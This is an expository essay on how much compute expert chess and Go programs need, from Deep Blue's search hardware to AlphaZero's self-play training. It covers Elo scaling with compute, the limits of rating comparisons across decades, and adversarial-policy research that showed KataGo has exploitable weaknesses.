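# Compute needed for expert chess and Go, from Deep Blue to self-play neural networks

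## How game programs use compute, and what is being compared

By 1957 a program on an IBM mainframe could play a complete game of chess, and Go programs appeared from about 1970. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The equivalent result in Go came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals. Programmers changed their methods several times, and they left unusually good records of how strong their programs were and, less consistently, of the hardware they used. These records help us estimate how many operations it takes to play at a given level, and how that number changed when the method changed. Such estimates are hard to make in most other areas of computing.

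### Search and evaluation

A classical chess program has two parts. The search tries moves, replies to those moves, and so on. The evaluation function scores the positions at the end of these lines without looking further ahead. Claude Shannon outlined this design in 1949, and Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that chess programs and chess machines were still following it fifty years later. In a handcrafted evaluation function, the programmers choose features such as material, mobility and king safety and give each one a weight, and the program adds up the results. Material counts most. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen.

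A small example tree from *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) shows how search and evaluation work together. The program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the positions after A at 3 and 6. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2, so B is worth at most 2, whatever the second reply leads to. The program therefore plays A without evaluating the fourth position. Minimax is the rule of taking the best score on the program's turn and the worst on the opponent's, and alpha-beta search is the shortcut that skips the fourth position.

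The shortcut saves little in a tree of four positions but far more in a larger one. If every position offers *w* legal moves, a search to a depth of *d* plies (a ply is one move by one side) ends in *w*^*d* positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of ten moves per position, where four plies require 10,000 evaluations and six plies require 1,000,000. At its best, alpha-beta search needs only 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1 evaluations when *d* is even, or 1,999 for the six-ply tree. It needs fewer because one refutation is enough to reject a bad move, so the search has to try every move for one side but only a single good answer for the other. A program can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

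This best case depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the worst move first, alpha-beta search saves nothing. According to Plaat, strong programs come close to the ideal, trying the best move first in more than 90% of positions.

A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. Regan estimates that cutoffs alone reduce the effective number to about six per ply, and that later heuristics bring it below two. These heuristics give up the guarantee of finding the minimax answer. For instance, they search moves that look unpromising to a smaller depth, and occasionally miss something. A twelve-ply search would cover about 3 × 10^18 positions at 35 moves per ply, about two billion at six, and 4,096 at two. Real search trees are far less regular than this, since programs follow forcing lines well beyond the nominal depth, but the arithmetic shows how much of the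 progress in chess could come from software without changing the basic design.

### Why Go was harder

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and roughly 130,000 in Go. Even with perfect move ordering, ten times as much compute lets a chess program search about 1.3 plies deeper and a Go program only about 0.8.

The other obstacle was evaluating positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, strong players capture few of them, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. Territory may remain unsettled until late in the game. Nobody found a formula that estimated it quickly and accurately enough for a search to rely on, and Go programs built like chess programs never got beyond amateur level.

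This second obstacle seems to have been the more serious one. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has around 92 legal moves per position, far more than chess, yet chess techniques often carry over to it because counting material works there too.

### Three families of programs

The methods fall into three families that use compute differently. Brute-force programs with handcrafted evaluation examine as many positions as possible and use little compute on each. Monte Carlo programs use it to run simulations. In the early Go programs, these were quick games played to the end, whose results took the place of the missing evaluation function. Programs with self-play neural networks examine relatively few positions, but run each one through a large network that estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Training that network beforehand also takes a great deal of compute.

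The compute behind a move is the number of positions examined multiplied by the operations spent on each. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second in 1997, and Hsu estimated that each would have taken a general-purpose computer up to 40,000 instructions, or up to about 8 trillion instructions per second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, examined 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined nearly 900 times fewer positions but did not necessarily use fewer operations, so position counts alone can mislead. Comparing operations also requires assumptions about how to convert between such different kinds of hardware.

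### Play compute and training compute

Play compute is the compute a program uses to choose a move, or all the moves of a game, after any training is over. Training compute is the compute used to produce the program's learned parts, including generating the self-play games that served as training data. Deep Blue used little training compute, but its developers spent years refining its evaluation function, and operation counts don't include that human labour.

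AlphaZero, by contrast, used far more compute for training than for play. DeepMind trained the chess version for nine hours, during which 5,000 TPUs (Google's specialised chips for neural-network arithmetic) generated 44 million self-play games, with 800 simulations per move, and another 64 newer TPUs adjusted the network. The finished program played on a single machine with four TPUs. Ignoring differences between chip generations, the self-play games alone took 45,000 chip-hours, enough to run the four-chip machine continuously for about fifteen months.

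Training compute and play compute can also substitute for each other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and then had them play with searches of different sizes. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute cut the play compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less play compute than training compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that may arise.

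Using more compute for training to reduce the compute needed per move lowers the total only if the program plays enough moves. Suppose that training takes *T* units of compute and each move takes *p*. Raising training to 10*T* and lowering each move to *p*/15 adds 9*T* at the start and saves 14*p*/15 per move, so the exchange breaks even after about 9.6 × *T*/*p* moves. A single championship match would be too short to make up for the extra training, but a program that thousands of people run every day could use much less compute overall.

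Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an estimate that, with Monte Carlo tree search, this exchange spans about 1.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of 40) in either direction, and that the span shrinks abruptly as a program approaches perfect play.

Design choices can also affect training compute and compute per move differently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted curves to programs for two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same curves hold for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have become stronger on the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times larger. Those networks would also have needed more compute for every move, which matters in timed games. A single figure for "the compute AlphaZero needed" would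 not show this tradeoff.

### Measuring strength

Chess federations measure playing strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the score of the stronger one, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. On the World Chess Federation's scale, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master, and a grandmaster must reach 2500. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for players linked by a chain of games, so comparing ratings from different decades needs separate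 justification.

Elo ratings tend to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Thompson and colleagues collected figures for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. For Go programs, they found a gain of 246. In an older experiment, Ken Thompson had Belle, a chess machine he co-developed, play against itself at different search depths. Regan reports a gain of about 200 points per extra ply, or roughly 257 points per tenfold increase in compute if each ply multiplied the work by six.

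However, the two results measure slightly different things. Belle's program stayed the same while its search depth changed. In the historical data, later programs had both faster computers and better methods, so a regression on computing power alone attributes some of the gains from better software to hardware.

### The compute saving at fixed strength

To compare two methods, one can fix the compute and ask how much stronger the newer one plays, or fix the strength and ask how much less compute it needs. The second option gives the compute saving at fixed strength. If *C*(*R*) is the least compute with which a method reaches rating *R*, then

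saving at *R* = *C*(*R*) for the old method / *C*(*R*) for the new method

The ratio can compare play compute or training compute, and one can fall while the other rises. Researchers have used the same kind of measure outside games. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as its fixed level and found that training a network to that level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

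Quiescence search, an early refinement of chess search, shows how large the ratio can be. It continues past the normal depth as long as there are captures to resolve, so that the program does not count the pieces in the middle of an exchange. Hsu cites a measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by as much as a thousand, so the saving at that level of play could reach a factor of 250 to 500.

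The compute a new method saves usually varies with the level of play. Suppose two invented methods appear as straight lines on a graph with Elo on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. The old method gains 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the new one gains 300, and the lines cross at a rating of 2200. The saving at any rating is the horizontal distance between the lines.

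| Rating | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2200 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2500 | 320 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 2800 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3100 | 320,000 | 10,000 | 32 |

Below a rating of 2200, the new method needs more compute than the old one. At 3100 it needs 32 times less, although neither program has changed. Real programs show the same pattern. In the tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's rating rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that modern chess algorithms need about two orders of magnitude less compute than older ones, but adds that slow hardware weakens neural-network programs more than conventional ones.

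Real curves of Elo against compute also flatten. Belle gained less from each ply beyond the seventh, and each of the networks that Jones trained reached a plateau. Where the old method's curve flattens, a small advantage in Elo corresponds to a large saving in compute. A lead of 100 points equals a factor of 2.6 in compute if tenfold more compute adds 242 points, but a factor of 10 if it adds only 100. If the old method levels off below the chosen rating, no amount of compute will bring it to that rating, so the saving has no finite value.

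## Whether Elo ratings hold playing strength fixed across decades

Calculating the compute saving at fixed strength means comparing an old and a new program with the same Elo rating, so that rating must represent the same strength for both. Elo ratings do not guarantee this, because only the differences between them are meaningful and each organisation sets the level of its own list.

### Separate pools

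Human chess players, chess engines and Go players are rated in separate pools. One ranking of Go professionals puts the best player above 3800, while the highest rating in human chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings cannot be compared, because no games link the two pools.

The two main engine lists are SSDF, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association has kept since 1984, and CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists. Both rate engines by playing them against each other, and Regan points out that such games do not link engine ratings to the human scale. Only games between people and programs can provide that link, and they are scarce. By his count, all the notable matches of 40 years under tournament conditions total in the low hundreds of games, with a dozen at most for any one version of a machine. An even score over twelve games leaves the rating uncertain by about 150 points either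 way, even if half the games are draws. SSDF originally set its level from tournament games against human players, and in 2000 it lowered the whole list by 100 points because that level had come to look too high.

Ratings also differ between lists. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* quotes a rating of 3745 for Stockfish 14 on CCRL's blitz list and 3544 for Stockfish 13 on another list. These are consecutive versions of the same program, so most of the 201-point difference probably comes from the choice of list.

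The test machines also changed. According to the same post, CCRL moved from a Pentium 90 through several generations to an Intel i7-4770K, which runs the test at 9.2 million positions per second. The early machines appear to be SSDF's, since CCRL only began in the mid-2000s. Either way, a rating from the 1990s describes a program running on a 1990s computer.

A change of hardware can substantially affect the ratings on SSDF's list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the list's top rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. SSDF had just moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with eight times the memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. CCRL and a third list also jumped without any new hardware, so Rybka must explain part of the rise. But the average program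 on SSDF's list gained 120 points, which is roughly how much larger SSDF's jump was than the others. Those 120 points probably came from the faster computer, so reading the list as a record of software alone would overstate how much the programming improved.

Thinking time also complicates comparisons between ratings. SSDF plays at tournament speed, around three minutes per move, while CCRL's blitz games allow about four seconds. At the 242 points per tenfold increase in compute that Thompson and colleagues found, 45 times as much thinking time should add 400 points of playing strength. But the average rating in a closed pool stays the same when every program gets more time. Only the order and spacing of the ratings change, in favour of programs that use the extra time better.

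### How gaps stretch and shrink

Stockfish's developers test each new version against older ones, and in these tests Stockfish 13 is rated 631 Elo points above Stockfish 3. On CCRL's list, where both versions also play unrelated engines, the gap is 379 points. A 631-point gap implies that Stockfish 13 would score 97% against Stockfish 3, while a 379-point gap implies 90%. The gap is probably larger in the developers' tests because versions of one engine share most of their evaluation and search. The newer version finds nearly everything the older one finds, and a little more, while an unrelated opponent can exploit weaknesses that both have.

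This matters a great deal when Elo is converted into compute. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, 631 points correspond to a factor of about 400 and 379 points to a factor of 37. A direct match with unequal thinking times gave a factor of 32, so the 379-point figure, from the list with many different opponents, was much more accurate here.

Forecasters ran into the same problem around 1990. After extensive self-play experiments, Hans Berliner and colleagues warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. That same year, the developers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3400. Regan contrasts this with a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which lists Deep Blue with a search depth of 13 plies and a rating of only 2700 to 2750.

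Draws have the opposite effect and compress the gaps at the top. Suppose that an engine rated *R* can draw a fraction *d* of its games against any opponent whatsoever, even a perfect one. It then scores at least *d*/2, and no opponent can earn a rating more than *x* points higher by playing it, where

*x* = 400 × log₁₀((1 − *d*/2) / (*d*/2))

If the engine can draw half its games, *x* is 191 points, but if it can draw 90% of them, *x* is only 35. Regan, who makes this argument, thinks the ceiling may be close in chess and further off in Go, where games last longer and a tiny margin separates a win from a loss. He does not measure *d*, so the formula doesn't give an actual ceiling. It does explain why a large improvement in a modern chess engine may add few points, because most of the games it could have won were draws before and remain draws. If Elo rises little with added compute near the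 top, the cause may therefore be the rules of chess more than any failure of the method.

Elo gaps are also hard to measure between very unequal opponents, because the weaker one almost never scores. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes an attempt to measure Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, a player 1,000 Elo points weaker should still score about three points in 1,000 games, so the gap is probably larger than that. But the result fits a gap of 1,500 Elo points just as well as one of 2,500. By the post's estimate, collecting even ten draws would have taken 15 days on one processor core.

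### Better ways to compare old and new programs

The simplest way to compare two programs without Elo is to slow the stronger one down until they score about equally. The ratio of their thinking times is then the compute saving. The match needs at least 100 games for a useful margin of error, and its result is specific to the chosen speed. It can also be unfair to a program built for faster machines, whose design may not suit a tiny fraction of the thinking time.

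A second remedy is to use a chain of intermediate opponents. Four links of 300 points can span a gap of 1,200, and at each link the weaker program still scores about 15%, which is enough to measure. With 1,000 games per link, the margin of error is around 30 points for each link but only 60 for the whole chain, because random errors partly cancel. Systematic errors add up. If every link joins two versions of the same engine, for example, each link inflates the measured gap, and the total includes the inflation from all four.

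Other researchers have tried to rate the moves instead of the results. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec tested people and programs on 24 positions. The people solved between two and 21, with higher-rated players solving more, and the programs' scores roughly matched their existing ratings. Regan later had the engine Rybka 3 analyse essentially every legal move in thousands of games by players rated 1600 to 2700, and fitted a model of how often players at each level choose inferior moves. The model can then calculate an "Intrinsic Performance Rating", with an error margin, from any other player's moves. This method doesn't require common opponents, so it can place a program from 1978 and one from 2015 on the same scale.

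| Year | Program and event | Move-quality rating | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 against David Levy | 2120 ± 490 | 159 |
| 1983 | Belle, US Open | 2180 ± 300 | 279 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 | 205 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz on a phone | 2905 ± 165 | 290 |
| 2011 | Junior, computer championship | 3065 ± 120 | 311 |
| 2015 | Jonny, computer championship | 2970 ± 110 | 432 |

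The broad rise is clear, but the margins are wide. Hitech, Berliner's machine, came out at 3085 in one event of 1989 and 2445 in another. The method also works less well near the top of the scale because it measures agreement with Rybka 3. It probably loses resolution before 3100, and a program that played better than Rybka would lose credit for some of its best moves. It also doesn't reward a player for setting difficult problems. The method is a useful check on Elo for programs up to about the strength of Deep Blue, but it cannot show how much stronger the engines of the 2020s are. Regan concludes from it that the early estimates of computer strength were basically right.

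### When strength is more than one number

All these methods assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this fails. The researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play and rated far above human level. These programs eventually won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman search settings. From those games alone, the Elo formula would rate such an attacker about 600 points above KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it. The attacker won mainly by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until it was too late to save them. People learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

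KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 78% to 91% of their games against each defended program. KataGo's rating still predicts its results against ordinary opponents, but neither the rating nor an estimate of the compute behind it gives a minimum level of play against an opponent who has searched for KataGo's weaknesses.

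### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in the world, beat KataGo two games to one in handicap games that he started with two stones on the board. He lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

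In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match, and Morse put the two-stone advantage at about 18 points. In an even game White would also receive around 7.5 points for moving second, but here KataGo received half a point. Professionals usually lose even with two stones. Morse said that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of the casual online games in which it gives the same handicap, which would leave it some 380 Elo points ahead even after the handicap.

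KataGo's settings also favoured Shin. *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, an anonymous summary, reports that he had five hours plus overtime in the third game, while the program had 20 seconds per move. Morse believed that KataGo did not think during Shin's turns and that the organisers had toned down its features for handicap play. KataGo develops those features in training games where one copy gets more playouts (simulations per move) than the other and learns to complicate the game against a weaker opponent. Without them, KataGo tends to choose moves that would be best against an equal, which helps an opponent who only has to protect a lead. Shin protected his lead in the second game by playing a very long memorised opening sequence that filled a corner of the board.

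The hardware is less certain. Online commenters mention three or four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, and one guessed that KataGo ran more than 100,000 playouts per move. If they are right, KataGo had far less computing power than a large laboratory could supply, but it still searched extensively. These reports are too unreliable to support an estimate of the compute used during play.

Three games are too few to measure the difference in strength between the two players precisely. Shin's score corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points with the handicap included, but the 95% interval runs from about 390 points behind to 830 ahead. The match makes it plausible that two stones and a short time limit roughly close the gap between the best human and KataGo. It gives no reason to think that Shin would have had a chance in an even game.

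### What a constant gain in Elo means

Even a perfectly consistent Elo scale leaves open how steep the returns to compute are. Elo is the logarithm of an older measure, Bradley–Terry strength. If two players have strengths *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, the first should score *γ*₁ / (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂). A player three times as strong as another therefore scores 75%. Strength and the Elo rating *R* are related by

*γ* = 10^(*R*/400)

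up to a constant that depends on where the list puts its zero. Suppose that the rating rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute *C*. Then *γ* grows in proportion to *C*^(*b*/400). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, draw attention to this: a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in Bradley–Terry strength. With 242 points per tenfold increase the exponent is about 0.6, and doubling a program's strength takes about 3.1 times the compute.

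The table applies this rate to an invented program that starts at 2000 and keeps playing the same opponent, also rated 2000.

| Compute | Elo | Bradley–Terry strength | Score against the fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 2484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 2968 | 263 | 99.6% |

Each step adds the same number of Elo points and multiplies strength by four, but the last one raises the score by only about one percentage point. For someone who wants a program that beats a given human, extra compute eventually brings almost no benefit, while a developer competing with other developers gains the same advantage from every tenfold increase. Fogelson and colleagues note that the win rate has an upper limit, whereas Bradley–Terry strength may have none in a game without draws. In chess, draws may limit both.

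The choice of scale does not affect the compute saving at fixed strength. Relabelling a rating of 2726 as a strength of 65 changes the graph's vertical axis but not the horizontal distance between the old and new programs' curves. An error in placing the two programs on a common scale does change that distance. Stockfish's two published gaps differ by 252 points, which, at 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, changes the estimated saving by a factor of 11.

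## Deep Blue, 1997

### How the team arrived at a target speed

Deep Blue grew out of the observation that chess programs play better on faster computers. According to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), Chess 4.5, a Northwestern University program of the 1970s, gained more than 200 rating points on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual machine. Ken Thompson measured the effect more systematically by having Belle play against itself. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply added an average of 246 points in a 100-game experiment at depths of three to eight plies, and 217 points in a 300-game experiment at four to nine plies.

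Chess programmers turned these results into two rules of thumb. A program gains 200 rating points for each extra ply of search, or about 100 for each doubling of speed. The two rules do not quite agree, because if each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, 200 points per ply is only 77 points per doubling.

Belle's gains also seemed to shrink at greater depths, but each pairing consisted of only 20 games. If the deeper copy scored 15 points out of 20, the 95% interval for its advantage would run from about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz concluded that none of the early self-play experiments had enough games to measure the gain per ply reliably. His own experiment, with 17,150 games by the commercial program Fritz 6, established diminishing returns between five and twelve plies. At the time, evidence from real machines suggested the opposite. In the Computer History Museum's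 *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, recalled that people expected the curve to flatten at a rating of 2200, then 2400, then 2500, and redrew it each time a program passed that rating.

The Deep Blue team planned on gaining 200 rating points from each extra ply of search. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) expected a machine 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought to gain about 800 points, or some 270 per tenfold increase in speed. They therefore forecast a rating of 3400, which was overoptimistic.

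The 1995 paper contains a more modest calculation. Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in 1989, when he was rated about 350 points higher. The team added 200 points because he had studied the machine's games. Closing a gap of 550 points would take about three more plies. Each ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, so the machine would have to examine 216 times as many. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions per second, so its successor needed to examine about 150 million per second.

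### One search through three layers

The 1997 machine combined a 30-processor IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 480 chess chips designed by Hsu, 16 for each processor. Each chip had a move generator, an evaluation function and search control. It took about ten clock cycles on average to examine a position, and could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The move generator was a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square, that worked out all the possible moves at once.

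Hsu describes how the machine divided a 12-ply search. One of the 30 processors, the master, searched the first four plies in software, which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 processors then searched these positions four plies deeper, for another thousandfold increase. The chips searched the last four plies and then carried out the quiescence search. The software examined less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so the programmers could keep refining how the machine chose its lines even though the search on the chips was largely fixed.

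Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that the work was hard to divide evenly because some chip searches grew far larger than others. When a chip had examined more than 8,000 positions, its processor could abort the search and split the work into smaller pieces. Each worker also kept a spare job ready so that it would not have to wait for the master, but the master remained the bottleneck.

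In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. A plain 12-ply search would examine roughly two billion positions, and Deep Blue examined more than ten times as many. Much of the extra effort went into quiescence search and searching selected lines more deeply.

### Reconciling the reported speeds

| Measure | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| All 480 chips at full speed | about 1 billion |
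| Highest sustained speed in the 1997 match | 330 million |
| Typical speed in quiet positions | close to 200 million |
| Match average, searches longer than one minute | 126 million |
| Average in positions with long forcing lines | about 100 million |

The peak is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Hsu called it "guaranteed not to exceed" and gave 200 million as the sustained speed, which agrees with what Campbell and colleagues report for quiet positions. Their figure of 126 million comes from the match and includes the slower positions, so it is better for estimating how much compute Deep Blue used against Kasparov. It is slightly below the team's earlier target of 150 million.

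Most of the chips' capacity went unused because alpha-beta search is hard to run in parallel. The search uses the score of the first move in a position to dismiss alternatives with little searching, so other processors may have to wait for that score. Long forcing lines make this worse because they produce subtrees of very uneven size.

The number of positions examined also overstates the useful work, since processors running in parallel search some positions that a single processor would have skipped. In tests on one processor with 24 chips, the search ran 18 times as fast as on one chip in quiet positions, but only seven times as fast in tactical ones. For the full machine, Campbell and colleagues had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones. At those rates, the 480 chips did the work of roughly 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated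 ones.

### From positions to instructions

Hsu estimated that Deep Blue's work on each position was equivalent to up to 40,000 general-purpose instructions, or up to 8 trillion instructions per second. At that rate, a three-minute move takes about 1.4 × 10^15 instructions.

Most positions took much less work than this maximum. The chip had a fast evaluation, which took one clock cycle and covered the most valuable features, and a slow evaluation, which took eleven. If the fast score was far better or worse than the search required, the chip skipped the slow evaluation. At realistic search depths, about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

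Hsu gave lower figures on other occasions. In the slides of his 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he put a single chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. Fotland's notes on the same talk, *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998), record an estimate of about 10,000. The 1995 paper assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 for the earlier version of the chip. The 1997 chip had a larger evaluation function, but both versions divided evaluation into fast and slow parts in the same way and needed the slow part for about 15% of positions. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from assumptions about how efficiently a programmer could write the same functions in software.

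| Instructions per position | Positions per second | Instructions per second | Instructions per three-minute move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 200 million | 8 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 40,000 | 126 million | 5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^14 |
| 10,000 | 126 million | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| 2,500 | 126 million | 3 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^13 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 25, mostly because they assume different numbers of instructions per position. The figure of 10^15 per move is best treated as an upper estimate. Three minutes per move is also an average. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on one important move in the second game, or five times the usual compute.

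All these figures are for imitating the chip on an ordinary computer, which may take much more computation than playing equally good chess. The chip could compute every possible move before choosing one without taking extra time, but doing the same in software would waste computation. The instructions are also mostly integer and logical operations, so they can't be compared directly with the floating-point operations of a TPU system such as AlphaZero's.

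### Chess knowledge and selective search

Although people often describe Deep Blue as a pure brute-force machine, its developers put a great deal of work into evaluation. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with an adjustable value. Many of these patterns were closely related. For example, a single table had 1,024 entries for the value of each kind of piece on each square. Campbell and colleagues sort all the features into 38 groups.

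Chess books recommend placing rooks on open files, the columns without pawns. Joel Benjamin, the American grandmaster who worked with the team, pointed out that it can be better to line up pieces behind a pawn and open the file later, at the best moment. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu describes how he built a bonus for this into the chip, one of its more unusual features. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue lined up its pieces this way, and Kasparov had to spend the game defending.

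Deep Blue also searched selectively. Strong human players often look much further along a line when a move leaves the opponent only one good reply. Extending every such line by two plies would have made the search practically endless, so Deep Blue gave each forcing move and forced reply credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply, and tracked each side's credit separately. It searched a line more deeply only after one side's credit had passed a threshold of two plies. In two positions from the match, Campbell and colleagues estimated that a nominal 12-ply search reached as far as 30 to 40 plies along the most forcing lines. These extensions typically reduced the search depth everywhere else by about two plies.

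Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4 to 2 against a version of Deep Blue that had 216 chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions per second. The team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the next year improving the machine's chess knowledge by designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. Benjamin played against the machine every day, taking back moves until he found ways to exploit it. Hsu redesigned the chip, raising the number of evaluation features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. The programmers hardly touched the code that divided the search among the processors, although they knew it was inefficient.

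The number of chips also more than doubled between the matches, so Deep Blue's better result in 1997 does not show how much the new evaluation contributed. Better evidence came by accident early that year, when a hardware fault and a reduced clock speed left one of the new chips running at 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The chip won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs in games between machines. He added that this did not measure its real playing strength, because the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents.

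Programs that searched the same number of positions could also use different amounts of compute. At that search speed, a 180 MHz processor has only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles for each position, far fewer than the 10,000 to 40,000 instructions that Hsu estimated it would take to do his chip's work. Special-purpose hardware made the detailed evaluation practical, while a program on an ordinary computer would have had to search much more slowly to do it.

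### What the design left out

Deep Blue lacked two methods that could have reduced the number of positions it had to search. One was null-move pruning, in which the program lets one side skip a turn and searches the result to a smaller depth. If that side still stands well enough, it would almost certainly do so after a real move, and the program can skip the full search. The developers used null moves to detect threats but not to prune, because early research had not convinced them that such pruning was safe and they wanted every line searched to a reasonable minimum depth. By 2001 they thought that pruning might have improved the search significantly.

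The chips also lacked a transposition table, which stores earlier results so that the program does not have to search a position again when it arises from a different move order, as often happens. Deep Blue's software had one, but the chips examined more than 99% of the positions. Hsu had provided a connection for an external circuit that could have added a table to the chips, but the team ran out of time to use the connection.

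Hsu also estimated that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast. A program could therefore have reached Deep Blue's level with less compute, even with a handcrafted evaluation function, and later engines reached it on ordinary computers. Any compute saving calculated relative to Deep Blue includes the gain from removing these inefficiencies.

### What six games show about its strength

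Deep Blue won the May 1997 match against Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. Its score of 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points. Hsu took Kasparov's rating as 2815 and estimated Deep Blue's performance rating at about 2875, but warned against taking this estimate too seriously after so few games. An approximate 95% interval runs from 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above him, or about 2675 to 3125. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 450-point range corresponds to a factor of about 70 in compute.

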